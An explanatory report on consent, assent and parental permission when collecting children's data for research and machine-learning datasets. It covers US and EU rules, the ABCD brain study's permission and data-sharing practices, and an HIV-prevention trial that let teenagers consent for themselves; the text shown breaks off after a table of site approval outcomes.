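# Consent, assent and parental permission when collecting data from minors for research and machine-learning datasets

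## What consent, assent and parental permission are, and which rules apply

Consent is a person's own decision to take part in research or data collection, made with adequate information and without pressure. Minors are people below the legal age of majority, which is 18 in most places, and they usually cannot give legally recognised consent. Scientists need data about children to study how they grow, learn and fall ill. Developers of machine-learning systems (software that learns from examples) need it to build software that can understand a child's voice or read a child's X-ray. Whoever collects the data therefore has to rely on something other than the child's consent. This may be a parent's agreement, the child's own agreement, an ethics committee's decision that the researchers need not ask, or only an online service's terms of use.

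Whether a collector needs consent, assent or parental permission determines whom they ask, and it may also affect which children end up in the data. Children are scarce in many of the datasets used to train AI, and consent rules are an obvious possible cause. Judging how much those rules explain requires precise definitions, because lawyers, doctors and engineers use the same words for different things.

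### The terms, in one example

Suppose university researchers are building a speech dataset, a collection of recordings used to train software to turn speech into text. They invite a 10-year-old girl to read fifty sentences into a microphone.

They go to her mother first. If the mother learns what the recordings are for and agrees to let her daughter take part, she has given parental permission. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in its rules for research on children (Subpart D of 45 CFR 46), defines permission as the agreement of a parent or guardian. A parent is a biological or adoptive parent, and a guardian is someone legally authorised to consent to the child's general medical care. A grandmother who brings the girl to the recording session therefore cannot give permission unless she is the girl's legal guardian. Iowa State University's guidance for its researchers,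 *Vulnerable Populations* (2023), includes a warning about this.

Parental permission can be opt-in or opt-out. Under opt-in permission, researchers record a child only if a parent says yes. Under opt-out permission, they send a letter home and record every child whose parents do not write back to refuse, including those whose parents never opened the letter. Iowa State does not accept an unanswered letter as permission, so its researchers may use the opt-out method only if the ethics board has first waived the need for permission. Research on people needs this board's approval, and in the United States it is usually called an institutional review board (IRB).

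Assent is a child's own positive agreement to take part. Under the HHS definition, "mere failure to object" is not enough. If a girl sits down and starts reading because her mother told her to, and nobody has asked whether she wants to take part, the researchers do not have her assent. Iowa State accepts a spoken answer in many cases, and for very young children it suggests a simple question such as "May I read to you?"

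Dissent is a child's refusal or visible objection, in words or behaviour. A child recording sentences, for example, may say no, push the microphone away, or stop partway through and keep looking at the door. A parent's signed permission does not override the child's dissent. Iowa State extends this principle to infants, who cannot assent, and tells researchers not to force a crying infant to take part.

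A waiver is an ethics board's decision that researchers need not obtain consent, permission or assent for a particular study. For example, researchers might find a school archive with thousands of old recordings from reading tests, made by families who have since moved away. A board might waive permission and assent for these recordings, in which case the families would not hear about the dataset. HHS also lets a board waive permission where asking a parent would not reasonably protect the child, as with neglected or abused children. The board must then require another form of protection in place of parental permission.

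The board can dispense with a child's assent when the children are too young or too limited in ability to be consulted, when the study offers a health benefit unavailable elsewhere, or when the study meets the conditions for waiving an adult's consent. The first two exceptions do not apply to the girl at the microphone, because researchers can ordinarily consult a 10-year-old and reading fifty sentences aloud offers her no health benefit. Unless the board grants a waiver, the researchers need her assent as well as her mother's permission.

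### Why a parent's permission is not consent

Everyday speech and several laws use the term "parental consent". The reason for distinguishing consent from parental permission is clearest in the Belmont Report (1979), a statement of ethical principles by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which the US Congress created in 1974. The report's principle of "respect for persons" requires researchers to treat people as autonomous and to protect those whose autonomy is diminished.

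Consent is part of respecting autonomy. The Commission describes an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act on the result. It says others show respect by giving weight to that person's choices and not obstructing them unless they clearly harm someone else. An adult may therefore contribute voice recordings to a dataset for a poor reason or none. The consent is valid if they understood the request and felt no coercion, because it expresses their choice.

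A parent who gives permission is choosing for another person, and the Commission treated that choice as a form of protection. The third party who decides should be likely to understand the child's situation and "to act in that person's best interest". The mother's permission therefore has to meet a standard that an adult volunteer's consent does not. If she agrees only because the researchers pay well, an outsider can fairly ask whether the recording is good for the girl, or at least harmless to her.

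The Commission wanted the person who decides for a subject to be able to watch the research as it proceeds and withdraw the subject from it. Permission also runs out when a participant comes of age during a study. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) then require the participant's written consent to stay in the study, according to the Embassy of Good Science's *Consent and assent in research on children*. That rule fits a ten-year health study better than a dataset. The girl's participation ends in an afternoon, but her recordings may still be used to train software when she is 18, and a rule about continued participation does not obviously cover them.

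Because the child has not consented, the rules also limit what a parent may agree to. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024 revision), the medical profession's main statement on research ethics, allows research on people who cannot consent only if it is likely to benefit them personally or involves only minimal risk and minimal burden. HHS also sorts studies by risk, and asks for permission from one parent or both depending on the level.

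The UN *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) includes both a duty to protect children and a duty to listen to them. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. Article 12 gives children who can form views the right to express them, and requires that those views be given weight according to the child's age and maturity. Roughly, parental permission serves Article 3 and assent serves Article 12. The Convention binds governments, so it applies to people collecting data only through national law and professional guidance.

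The rules differ on how much a child's refusal counts when the two duties conflict. The Commission wanted researchers to honour objections unless the study offered a therapy unavailable elsewhere, and the CIOMS guidelines have a similar exception for participation that is the child's best medical option. The World Medical Association wrote in the Declaration that a participant's dissent "should be respected", and attached no exception. HHS never defines dissent. Under its rules a refusal counts because researchers need the child's assent, so if a board has waived assent, nothing in Subpart D lets the child veto participation. The Commission and CIOMS exceptions are both medical, so a child's refusal to record sentences would stand under all of these texts unless a board had waived assent under the HHS rules.

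Some specialists object to the whole scheme because they think "assent" demotes children who are capable of deciding. They rely on the English Gillick case of 1985, in which the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that a child under 16 can obtain medical advice and treatment without her parents' agreement if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. *Obtaining Consent in Research involving Children*, a UK guidance paper for researchers, applies this principle to research. If a child is competent, the child consents, and the parent may be the one who merely "assents". The paper quotes Alderson and Morrow, two experts on research with children, who would drop the word "assent" for competent children and think that a child with relevant experience can sometimes consent from around the age of four.

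This is a serious challenge to any fixed age of consent, but it has less force for data collection. According to the same guidance paper, English law on consent to research is uncertain, but researchers are legally entitled to rely on a competent child's consent if taking part is in the child's best interests. A child who seeks treatment usually meets that condition. It is much harder to argue that giving away fifty recorded sentences is in a 10-year-old's best interests, however well she understands the request.

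### Two bodies of law

The example so far has been a university study, in which an ethics board oversees every step. Much of the data used to train AI comes from companies, where the rules and oversight can be quite different.

Research ethics rules apply to a study and the institution behind it. Subpart D covers research that HHS conducts or supports, in the United States or abroad, and universities commonly send their other studies through the same review. The Declaration of Helsinki covers medical research, including research on identifiable data, and requires an ethics committee's approval before work begins. It is a professional code with no enforcement body of its own, but it says journals should not accept reports of research that breaks it.

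HHS exempts some research that these rules would otherwise cover. One exemption that extends to children covers some secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Publicly available data can qualify, so a federally funded team that studies children's pictures already posted in public may need neither parental permission nor assent.

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires any person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, such as a hospital, a university or a games company, to have a legal ground. Consent is one of six grounds. The others include performing a contract, carrying out a task in the public interest, and pursuing the collector's own "legitimate interests", provided the interests of the person concerned do not override them. The GDPR says this last condition matters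 particularly when that person is a child, so the ground is harder to use for children's data, but it is still available.

The GDPR's special rule on children's consent, Article 8, *Conditions applicable to child's consent in relation to information society services* (2020 text), applies only where the collector relies on consent as its legal ground, and only to online services offered directly to a child. If the child is below the age limit, a parent must give or authorise the consent. People often read the article more broadly. The UK guidance paper, for example, states that Article 8 requires researchers to get a parent's consent whenever they process the data of a child under 13 online, and omits the condition that consent must be the legal ground.

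The rules differ if a company in Europe uses its own money to offer the 10-year-old a phone game in which children read sentences aloud, and keeps the recordings to train a voice assistant. Subpart D does not apply because there is no federal grant, and the Declaration does not apply because the project is not medical research. In many countries the company does not have to go before an ethics board. Only data protection law governs the recordings. If the company relies on consent, a parent has to agree, but Article 8 does not require the child's assent, so the company may accept the mother's consent without asking the girl whether she minds. If the company instead claims a legitimate interest, Article 8 does not apply, and the company has to show that the girl's interests do not outweigh its own. It would still have to tell the family what it was doing.

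A European university that made the same recordings would have to satisfy both bodies of law. Its lawyers might name a public-interest task as the legal ground for processing, and its ethics board could still require the mother's permission and the girl's assent. A signed form can thus be an ethical requirement without being the legal ground, and the two are often confused in descriptions of datasets.

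### The age limits

The age threshold for parental consent differs between data protection laws. In the US it is 13, under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). Article 8 of the GDPR sets a default of 16 in the EU but lets member states go as low as 13. Germany kept 16 and Austria chose 14. The threshold is 13 in the UK under section 9 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Child's consent in relation to information society services* (2018), 14 in China under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, and 18 in India under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the government is bringing into force in stages.

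| Rule | Age | What changes at that age |
|---|---|---|
| Age of majority | 18 in most places | The person can give legally valid consent. The UN Convention treats everyone under 18 as a child unless national law sets an earlier majority. |
| United States, COPPA | 13 | An online service no longer needs verifiable parental consent before it collects personal data. |
| EU, GDPR Article 8 | 16, or a lower national age of at least 13 | The person can agree alone to an online service's use of their data. The age matters only where consent is the legal ground. |
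| United Kingdom, Data Protection Act 2018 | 13 | As in the EU. Preventive and counselling services fall outside the rule. |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | 14 | The collector no longer needs the consent of a parent or guardian. |
| India, Digital Personal Data Protection Act | 18 | The collector no longer needs a parent's verifiable consent. |
| England, medical treatment | No fixed age under 16 | A child who passes the Gillick test can agree to treatment. From 16 the law presumes competence. |

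The age thresholds in these rules mean different things. Under COPPA, a service's duty towards parents ends when a child turns 13. That does not make a 13-year-old fit to consent, and a university researcher's ethics board will still treat them as a child. "Verifiable parental consent" is COPPA's term for permission that the service obtains by a method reasonably sure to reach the parent and not the child. The EU's figure is an age of digital consent, the age from which a person may agree alone to an online service's use of their data. Gillick sets no age because the court looked to the child's understanding. A 15-year-old who speaks into the same phone game in five countries could agree alone in Britain and China, would need a parent's permission in Germany and India if the firm relied on consent, and would fall outside COPPA in the United States.

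In the UK, section 72 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets ministers change the age of digital consent to anywhere between 13 and 16 by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and set different ages for different services. They can also make rules on how services verify the age of someone who consents. The government's consultation from March to May 2026 included raising the age among its options, according to Inside Privacy's *UK government launches consultation on children's online experiences* (2026).

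On 15 June the UK government announced that it would stop social media companies from serving under-16s. DCMS's *New rules to protect children online* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives spring 2027 as the start. Unlike a consent age, the ban would determine who may hold an account, whatever a parent thinks. It would affect training data only indirectly, by reducing what young people post.

The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September, would work in the same way. Social networks and video platforms could open accounts for people aged 15 and over, and parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the draft leaves Article 8 unchanged. A German 15-year-old could then open an account without a parent but would still need a parent's consent to the data processing it involves.

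### From an age limit to an eligibility rule

None of the limits in the table forbids collecting data from children, but they add work. An adult who contributes to a speech dataset reads a page and clicks a button. For the 10-year-old, the researchers have to find a parent or guardian, verify the relationship, explain the project and record the answer. If they work at Iowa State, they must also write an explanation that a child can follow, obtain her assent, match her form to her mother's, keep a second adult within sight and pass a background check before they meet her. A company that relies on consent under the GDPR avoids most of these steps, but Article 8 requires it to make "reasonable efforts" to verify the parent's agreement. Bird & Bird, an international law firm, notes that under European guidelines the effort should be in proportion to the risk.

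When a project recruits online in many countries, the age below which it must involve a parent also depends on where each volunteer lives. Except in the few places where majority comes later than 18, the project can satisfy every row of the table, and avoid involving parents, by stating on its recruitment page that participants must be 18 or over. If it wants voices in general rather than children's voices in particular, it can fill its quota with adults. Because no one asked any minors to take part, they are missing from the dataset and there is no record of them refusing.

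Research ethicists have grown less tolerant of excluding children. In 1979 the National Commission gave "adults before children" as an example of a fair order of preference in choosing research subjects. Under the 2016 CIOMS guidelines, health research should instead include children unless there is a strong scientific reason to leave them out. The 2024 Declaration obliges researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable groups against the harms of including them. Iowa State tells its researchers that wanting to avoid parental consent is generally not an adequate reason for excluding children. Data protection law has no equivalent to these research norms, and a company can exclude everyone under 18 without explaining why.

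It is harder to establish how often collectors exclude minors to avoid the burden of getting parental permission. Iowa State's warning suggests that some are tempted to, since a university has little reason to rule out an excuse that nobody makes, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Collectors could also exclude minors because they fear scandal, use a payment system open only to adults, or are building a product for adults. If the burden of reaching parents keeps children out, children should be missing where collectors had to ask parents, and present where collectors had a waiver, relied on a company's terms of use or ignored the requirement.

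## A national study of 12,000 children whose data are shared

Researchers on the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study built one of the largest datasets on growing brains, even though they needed a parent's permission for every child. Between 2016 and 2018, they enrolled 11,880 children aged 9 and 10 at 21 sites across the United States and planned to follow them for ten years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funds the study and lets approved scientists elsewhere use the data. By May 2026, researchers had published more than 1,700 articles using the data, and collection was nearing its end, according to Psychiatric News' *10 Years of the ABCD Study* (2026).

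### How a child joined

The investigators recruited mainly through schools. They drew a probability sample of public and private elementary schools around the 21 sites, giving each school a known chance of selection and taking account of race, income and how urban the area was. Over 20% of American 9- and 10-year-olds lived in those areas, according to *Delineating and validating higher-order dimensions of psychopathology*. Staff gave classroom talks, handed out materials, invited every child of the right age in the sampled schools and screened families by telephone, as *Longitudinal associations between screen time activities and working memory neural signatures* describes. Permission was opt-in, so children were not enrolled if their families did not respond.

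The University of Colorado Boulder, one of the study's sites, uses an eleven-page form, *Parent Permission for Child to Act as a Research Subject*, approved in August 2024. A full visit takes six to seven hours and includes up to two hours of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), tests of memory and language, and an interview about mood, friends and drugs. Staff also collect saliva for DNA analysis and may ask for hair, shed baby teeth and school records. One signature covers most of this, but parents answer separately about blood samples, a Fitbit activity tracker and an app that logs phone use. A parent who agrees to the Fitbit must also accept the manufacturer's terms, which the researchers do not control.

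The children gave written assent, and staff put parent and child in separate rooms during the sessions, according to *Application of the RDoC Framework to Predict Alcohol Use and Suicidal Thoughts*. A child may skip any question or stop a scan. If a test finds alcohol or drugs, the Colorado staff discuss the result with the parent only if the child agrees, so parents may never learn some of the information they allowed staff to collect. Staff can break confidentiality if they suspect abuse or a danger to someone's life.

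The Colorado site pays the child $100 for the first visit, rising to $200 in the ninth year, and deducts $75 if the child declines the scan without a reason such as braces. Parents typically receive $200, according to *Associations Among Cyberbullying Victimization, Inhibitory Control, Neural Activation of Error Processing*. Paying parents looks awkward if their permission is supposed to protect the child, but at least part of the money pays for their own time, because they also answer questions about themselves as research subjects and sign a separate form, University of Colorado Boulder's *Adult Consent to Act as a Research Subject*.

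### One signature or two

Unless an ethics board waives parental permission, the number of parents who must sign depends on which of four HHS risk categories the board puts the study in.

| Section of 45 CFR 46 | Research it covers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | One parent, if the board finds that sufficient |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with the prospect of direct benefit to the child | One parent, if the board finds that sufficient |
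| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk, with no direct benefit, but likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Both parents |
| 46.407 | Research that fits none of the other sections but could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | Both parents, after national review |

Minimal risk means a risk no greater than that of daily life or of routine physical or psychological examinations. Where the table requires both parents, one can sign alone if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child. For studies under 46.405, the board must also find that the benefit justifies the risk and that the balance between them is at least as good as that of the available alternatives. Studies under 46.407 also need approval from the Secretary of HHS, who decides after consulting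 experts and giving the public a chance to comment.

A brain-imaging study reached that national level in 2004. NIH researchers wanted to give one dose of the stimulant dextroamphetamine to children with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and scan their brains. Section 46.406 could not cover the healthy children because they had no disorder to study, so an expert panel had to consider the proposal.

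ABCD participants were also healthy when they joined, but they take no drug. University of Colorado Boulder tells parents to expect no direct benefit to the child, which rules out 46.405, and 46.406 fits poorly because the children have no common disorder. The form has one line for a parent's signature, so the board appears to have put the study under 46.404. That means it judged the scan, the needle and the questions about traumatic events to be no riskier than ordinary life or a routine check-up. This is plausible for the scan, because MRI uses no radiation and has no known biological risks, though some children find the tube frightening.

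### May a parent volunteer a child?

Parents who enroll a child in the ABCD study give up some of the child's time, blood and privacy to help other children. In the 1970s, two American theologians disagreed about whether parents may ever do this.

Paul Ramsey, a Protestant at Princeton, argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that parents have no authority to enroll a child in research that serves only others. He held that consent makes the subject a partner in the research, who adopts its purpose as their own. A small child cannot do this, and nobody can do it for the child. In his view, parents have authority over a child's body because they have a duty to care for the child, so they may agree to an untested treatment that could help the child or to a trial that could protect the child from a threatening epidemic.

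Ramsey objected to using the child even when the risk was low and no harm resulted. He held that a person can be wronged without being injured, as when a stranger touches them without permission. On this view, a researcher who takes a few drops of blood from a healthy baby for someone else's benefit wrongs the baby, even if the baby is unharmed.

Richard McCormick, a Jesuit, replied in *Proxy Consent in the Experimentation Situation* (1974). He began with a case that Ramsey accepted, in which a parent consents to a sick baby's treatment. People usually justify this by presuming that the baby would want to be treated. McCormick accepted the presumption but did not base it on the baby's wishes, since a baby has no settled ones. He argued that life and health are goods that everyone ought to pursue, so we may say that the child would choose treatment because the child ought to.

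McCormick then extended this reasoning to other people's lives and health, which are also goods that each of us ought to help secure when doing so requires almost nothing of us. A child would therefore agree to a trivial contribution, because the child ought to, and the parent can reasonably presume that agreement. McCormick limited this duty to well-designed research that needs children as subjects and involves no discernible risk or undue discomfort. Anything more would be generosity, which a parent cannot exercise on a child's behalf.

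Ramsey answered in 1976 that if everyone owes medicine a small service, researchers could conscript unwilling adults for harmless experiments. He also thought McCormick had treated the infant as a miniature adult with duties to society. A defender of McCormick can reply that adults can decide for themselves, so we must ask them even when we think they should say yes. That answers the worry about conscription, but it does not show that an infant has duties. Ramsey's own position has a problem too, since doctors need measurements from healthy children to recognise illness in sick ones. He accepted that a conscientious researcher might go ahead, but wanted that person to admit to doing wrong.

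The ABCD children were old enough to say whether they wanted to take part, which weakens Ramsey's objection. A 10-year-old can share the purpose of a brain study to some degree. McCormick's argument faces a different problem, because it depends on the parent being able to see that the burden is trivial. A parent can judge the burden of an afternoon in a scanner much more easily than the unknown uses that scientists will find for a child's DNA over the following decades.

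### What the minimal-risk standard settles

HHS issued Subpart D in 1983 and mostly adopted McCormick's position. A parent may enroll a healthy child in research that does not benefit the child, provided the risk is minimal.

Critics object that it is unclear exactly where minimal risk ends. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* (2004), Shah, Whittle, Wilfond and colleagues asked 188 ethics board chairs to rate the risk of a list of procedures. A single blood draw was the only one that a majority called minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% more than that. These ratings determine how many parents must sign, and they can determine whether a local board may approve a study that offers the children no direct benefit.

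In 2005, David Wendler, a bioethicist at NIH, objected that daily life is a poor measure of the risks a child should bear for strangers, because parents let children ride in cars and play rough sports for the children's own benefit. He proposed comparing research risks with the risks children take in charitable activities, where they also act for others. That seems a better match for ABCD, although people could still argue about which charitable activities to count.

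In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court came close to Ramsey's rule. The case concerned a Baltimore study that measured lead in the blood of children living in houses where lead paint had been partly removed. The court held that parents could not agree to research that offered a child no treatment and carried any risk of injury. It then explained that it meant risk beyond the minimal kind found in any endeavour, which brought its rule back close to the federal standard.

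### Who can use the data

The Colorado site tells parents that the study's coded data will go into NIH databases "broadly for research and development of new methods" and may have commercial value. Parents who agree to their child's participation also agree to those uses. The quoted wording readily covers machine learning. The study replaces names and addresses with a code and keeps them separate from the data.

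NBDC Data Hub's *Data Access Process*, the guide to the NIH platform that now holds the data, describes how scientists get access. They must belong to a research institution that NIH recognises, describe their project in up to 250 words, including a plan for deleting the data, and sign an agreement, which an official of the institution also signs. A committee of federal staff then checks whether the request is reasonable and fits the terms, but does not judge the quality of the science. Successful applicants must score at least 90% on a quiz about responsible use, with unlimited attempts, and their access lasts a year.

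Most of these researchers never go through the kind of ethics review that governed the original data collection. Rakesh, Sadikova and McLaughlin, in *Beyond the income‐achievement gap*, report that the ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles, ruled that analyses of the released data were not human subjects research. The children's main protection is then the researchers' agreement with NIH. NIH's 2023 draft of that agreement prohibited users from identifying participants, passing the data to outsiders or doing research that stigmatises a group. Anyone who publishes separate findings about American Indian or Alaska Native participants needs a second agreement.

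In January 2026, the New York Times reported that a group had used data from ABCD and other studies to promote claims about racial differences, which made public the weakness of relying on an agreement. The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* confirms that one researcher gave misleading information to gain access, and that he and his collaborators broke the terms. NIH revoked his access and told him to delete the data. The study's leaders had known earlier but had not told families, because they did not want to cause distress or draw more attention to the work. That decision dismayed some families.

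In *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, the ABCD Study's leaders stress that nobody's identity leaked. That is true and important, but it does not answer the main complaint. A Black parent who agreed to a study of healthy development had good reason to object to this use even if no one could trace a record to her child. Colorado's long account of privacy risks deals mostly with identification. NIH has since moved the data to the new platform, which requires training and has stricter security, but a determined applicant could still lie about a project's purpose.

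### Turning 18

ABCD participants began turning 18 around 2024, and the youngest will do so in about 2027. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees these rules, tells investigators to obtain participants' own consent once they turn 18, unless an ethics board waives it.

ABCD uses a new consent form for participants who have become adults. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Adult Participant*, the investigators remind participants that they joined with their own assent and a parent's permission, and invite them to continue. The tests and payments are much the same, and researchers may still interview a parent about the family, but the participant now decides alone about the blood draw, the tracker and the release of school records.

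Some participants will have moved or stopped answering. Researchers cannot carry on as before without their consent or a waiver. Hospitals largely agree on this principle. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Obtaining Informed Consent from Adults Who Were Children When Enrolled* (2025) allows a waiver only if continuing involves no more than minimal risk and the research could not practicably go on without one. According to NIH's *Research Involving Children*, the agency's own board requires adult consent even to analyse old data or samples, as long as the participant is identifiable.

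That last condition matters for shared data. The ABCD team holds a list that links codes to names, but an outside scientist who downloads the coded files does not. If a board decides that this scientist's work is not research on human subjects, the participant's turning 18 does not affect it. An adult who never replies to the invitation gives no new data, but their childhood scans and answers presumably stay in the database, so the use of that record is in effect opt-out.

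### Taking data back

The ABCD Study's *6.1 data release* (2025) covers 11,868 of the 11,880 participants. The other 12 withdrew consent to share their data. It is hard to tell whether the remaining families are content with sharing or have never thought about it.

Colorado makes the same limited promise to parents and to adult participants. If someone objects to future use, the investigators will try to prevent it in further studies, but they cannot find and stop research once they have shared the material widely. They will also destroy the list linking names to codes when the study ends, which protects privacy but means that if a participant has second thoughts at 30, there may be nobody who can identify her record.

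The newer access rules make recalling data a little more feasible than Colorado suggests. NIH knows which institutions have the data, and each agreement expires after a year unless the user renews it. Users must delete downloaded copies when the project or the agreement ends. According to NBDC Data Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each release contains data from all earlier visits, and the platform no longer offers old versions. The next release can therefore leave out the data of a participant who withdraws, and older copies containing those data should gradually disappear.

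Deletion depends largely on data users honoring their agreements, and a user who repeatedly renews may keep an older copy for years. The 2023 draft required deletion when a project or agreement ended, but not when a participant changed their mind. Published averages would stay in print regardless. Whether anyone must delete a model trained on withdrawn data is a separate question, which US regulators faced over Amazon's Alexa recordings.

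### Who is missing

The investigators excluded some children before their parents could decide whether to enroll them. They left out children who were not fluent in English and those whose parents spoke neither English nor Spanish well. They also excluded children with intellectual disability, moderate or severe autism, a history of traumatic brain injury, or metal implants that make a scan unsafe. Because they recruited through schools, they had no regular way to reach homeschooled children.

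Among eligible families, those with higher incomes and more educated parents were more likely to be in the sample, and Asian children were under-represented. The researchers recruited extra children from some groups, including African American children, according to *Post-traumatic stress disorder in a national sample of preadolescent children*. Permission probably accounts for part of the income gap, since a parent has to read a long form and find most of a day for each visit. But time off work and transport would matter even without a permission form. ABCD used one permission rule throughout, so its data cannot separate these causes. An HIV-prevention trial that let teenagers consent for themselves is more informative on this point.

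Participants also drop out. In the 6.1 release, 10,973 took part in the two-year visit, 9,739 in the four-year visit and 8,885 in the five-year visit, for which data were nearly complete. The five-year figure is about 75% of those who started. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, so parents' and children's decisions explain only part of the decline.

Statisticians use weights to correct for the uneven sample. Steven Heeringa and Patricia Berglund describe the method in *A Guide for Population-Based Analysis of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study Baseline Data* (2020). They compared the participants with children in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to estimate how likely a child with given characteristics, such as age, race and family income, was to be in ABCD. Children from under-represented groups then count for more. For example, if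 children from poorer families make up 20% of the population but 16% of a sample, each of them counts as 1.25 children.

Weights work well for national averages, as long as the poorer families who joined resemble those who did not. They cannot make up for children whom the investigators excluded altogether, and they help little if a researcher later discards more data from some groups than from others. Cosgrove and colleagues found this kind of uneven loss in *Limits to the Generalizability of Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies of Youth* (2022). Children who move in the scanner produce blurred data, and the stricter the limit on movement, the larger the share of remaining ABCD children who came from white and better-off families. The parents of the excluded children had all given permission, so the loss was not due to refused consent.

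Machine-learning results on ABCD data raise a similar difficulty. In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, Li, Bzdok, Chen and colleagues (2022) used ABCD and a separate dataset of adults to train models that predict behavioural measures, such as cognitive test scores, from how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while a person lies at rest. When most of the training data came from white Americans, the models generally made larger errors for African Americans.

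Li and colleagues then trained models only on African American participants. Predictions for African Americans improved but remained less accurate than those for white participants, which suggests that scarce training data was not the whole problem. The remaining difference could come from the behavioural tests, or from standard brain maps built largely from white adults. ABCD had deliberately enrolled Black children with their parents' permission, but this did not make the predictions equally accurate.

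## An HIV-prevention trial that let teenagers consent for themselves

The Adolescent Medicine Trials Network (ATN), an NIH-funded group of clinics that studies HIV in young people, ran ATN 113, a US trial of medicine to prevent HIV. Between August 2013 and September 2014, the researchers enrolled 78 males aged 15 to 17 who had sex with men. They relied on self-consent, accepting each minor's own consent without asking a parent. No earlier US trial of an HIV-prevention drug had done this. In the ABCD study, by contrast, a parent signed for every child.

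The trial tested pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a daily pill that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for adults in 2012, based on three trials that included no one under 18. Doctors could still prescribe it to teenagers, but they had no trial evidence on how it affected growing bones. People aged 13 to 24 made up 22% of new US infections in 2014, and four in five of those were young men who had sex with men. Excluding minors from the earlier trials spared them the risks of research, but it left teenagers who later took the pill without safety data for their age group.

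### What a permission form would have revealed

Unlike the ABCD form, a parental permission form for ATN 113 would have revealed a son's sex life to his parents if it honestly described who could join. To qualify, a teenager had to report at least one of four things from the previous six months: anal sex without a condom with a partner who had HIV or might have it, anal sex with three or more male partners, sex in exchange for payment or shelter, or a sexually transmitted infection.

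Some participants had reason to fear that. Of the 78, 62 lived mainly in a parent's home, and 12 said a parent or guardian had at some point thrown them out or asked them to leave because of their sexuality.

The network's investigators also expected the teenagers at highest risk to stay away if they needed a guardian's permission, according to *Moral conflict and competing duties*, an interview study of how the trial began. For *Self-Consent for HIV Prevention Research Involving Sexual and Gender Minority Youth*, researchers showed 60 sexually active teenagers aged 14 to 17 a video about a PrEP study, then questioned them in an online survey and discussion groups. The teenagers described needing a guardian's permission as a significant barrier, especially if they were not "out". However, the study in the video was hypothetical, and nobody ran a version of ATN 113 that required permission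 for comparison. Requiring permission would probably have kept some teenagers away, but the number is unknown.

### How a minor can count as an adult

US law offers three ways to enroll a minor in research without a parent's permission. ATN 113 used the one that depends on HHS's definition of children as people who have not reached "the legal age for consent to treatments or procedures involved in the research" where the research takes place. That age varies with the treatment. If a state lets a 16-year-old consent to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection, he is not a "child" in a study of that treatment and consents as an adult would. He would still be a child in a brain-scan study and would need a parent's permission to join.

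The definition was harder to apply to PrEP because PrEP prevents infection rather than treating it. *Preexposure Prophylaxis for Prevention of HIV Acquisition Among Adolescents* (2020), a clinical guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a 2017 review of state laws. The review found that every state let at least some minors consent to diagnosis and treatment of sexually transmitted infections, and none explicitly barred them from consenting to PrEP. Only seven had laws that explicitly covered both HIV and prevention. In the other states, lawyers had to decide whether "treatment" could include a pill that prevents infection.

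The other two ways are waivers. One, section 46.408(c), covers neglected or abused children and others whom a parent's permission would not reasonably protect. The National Commission, whose recommendations lie behind the rule, listed more cases. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* recounts that these included research on conditions for which adolescents can legally get treatment without their parents' consent. HHS left that ground out of the text, but boards widely recognise it.

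A board can also waive permission for a study that involves no more than minimal risk, if researchers could not practicably do it otherwise and the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare. This suits surveys and interviews. Northwestern University's board granted such a waiver for an online advisory council of LGBTQ+ teenagers, described in *Engaging LGBTQ+ Youth in Human-Centered Design of a Digital Health Intervention*. The board reasoned that asking parents could out participants and would bias the sample. Another board, reviewing a smartphone study of suicidal thoughts in a similar group, required permission for everyone aged 13 to 17, according to *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*.

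ATN 113 could not use either waiver because it tested a drug under FDA rules. Emory University's *Waiver of Parental Permission* explains that the FDA has no counterpart to 46.408(c). The FDA allows waivers of consent only for certain emergency research and, since 2017, for minimal-risk investigations, and a year of daily medication fits neither category. A teenager could join without a parent's permission only if state law made him an adult for this purpose.

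### Thirteen sites and one protocol

The network consulted its own ethics panel, the FDA and OHRP. All agreed that the teenagers could consent for themselves where state law allowed it, and left each site's ethics board to interpret that law. *Adolescent Self-Consent for Biomedical HIV Prevention Research* (Gilbert, Knopf and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 17 researchers at 13 sites in 12 states about how this worked in practice.

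| Outcome | Sites |
|---|---|
| Board approved | 7 |
| Board refused | 3 |
| Researchers never submitted, after a warning from the board or a lawyer | 2 |
| Researchers withdrew the application at the network's request | 1 |

Two of the boards had no court rulings to guide them and reached opposite conclusions from state laws with almost the same wording. Some board members feared that they or their institutions would be liable if a participant was harmed, and legal advice did not always reassure them.

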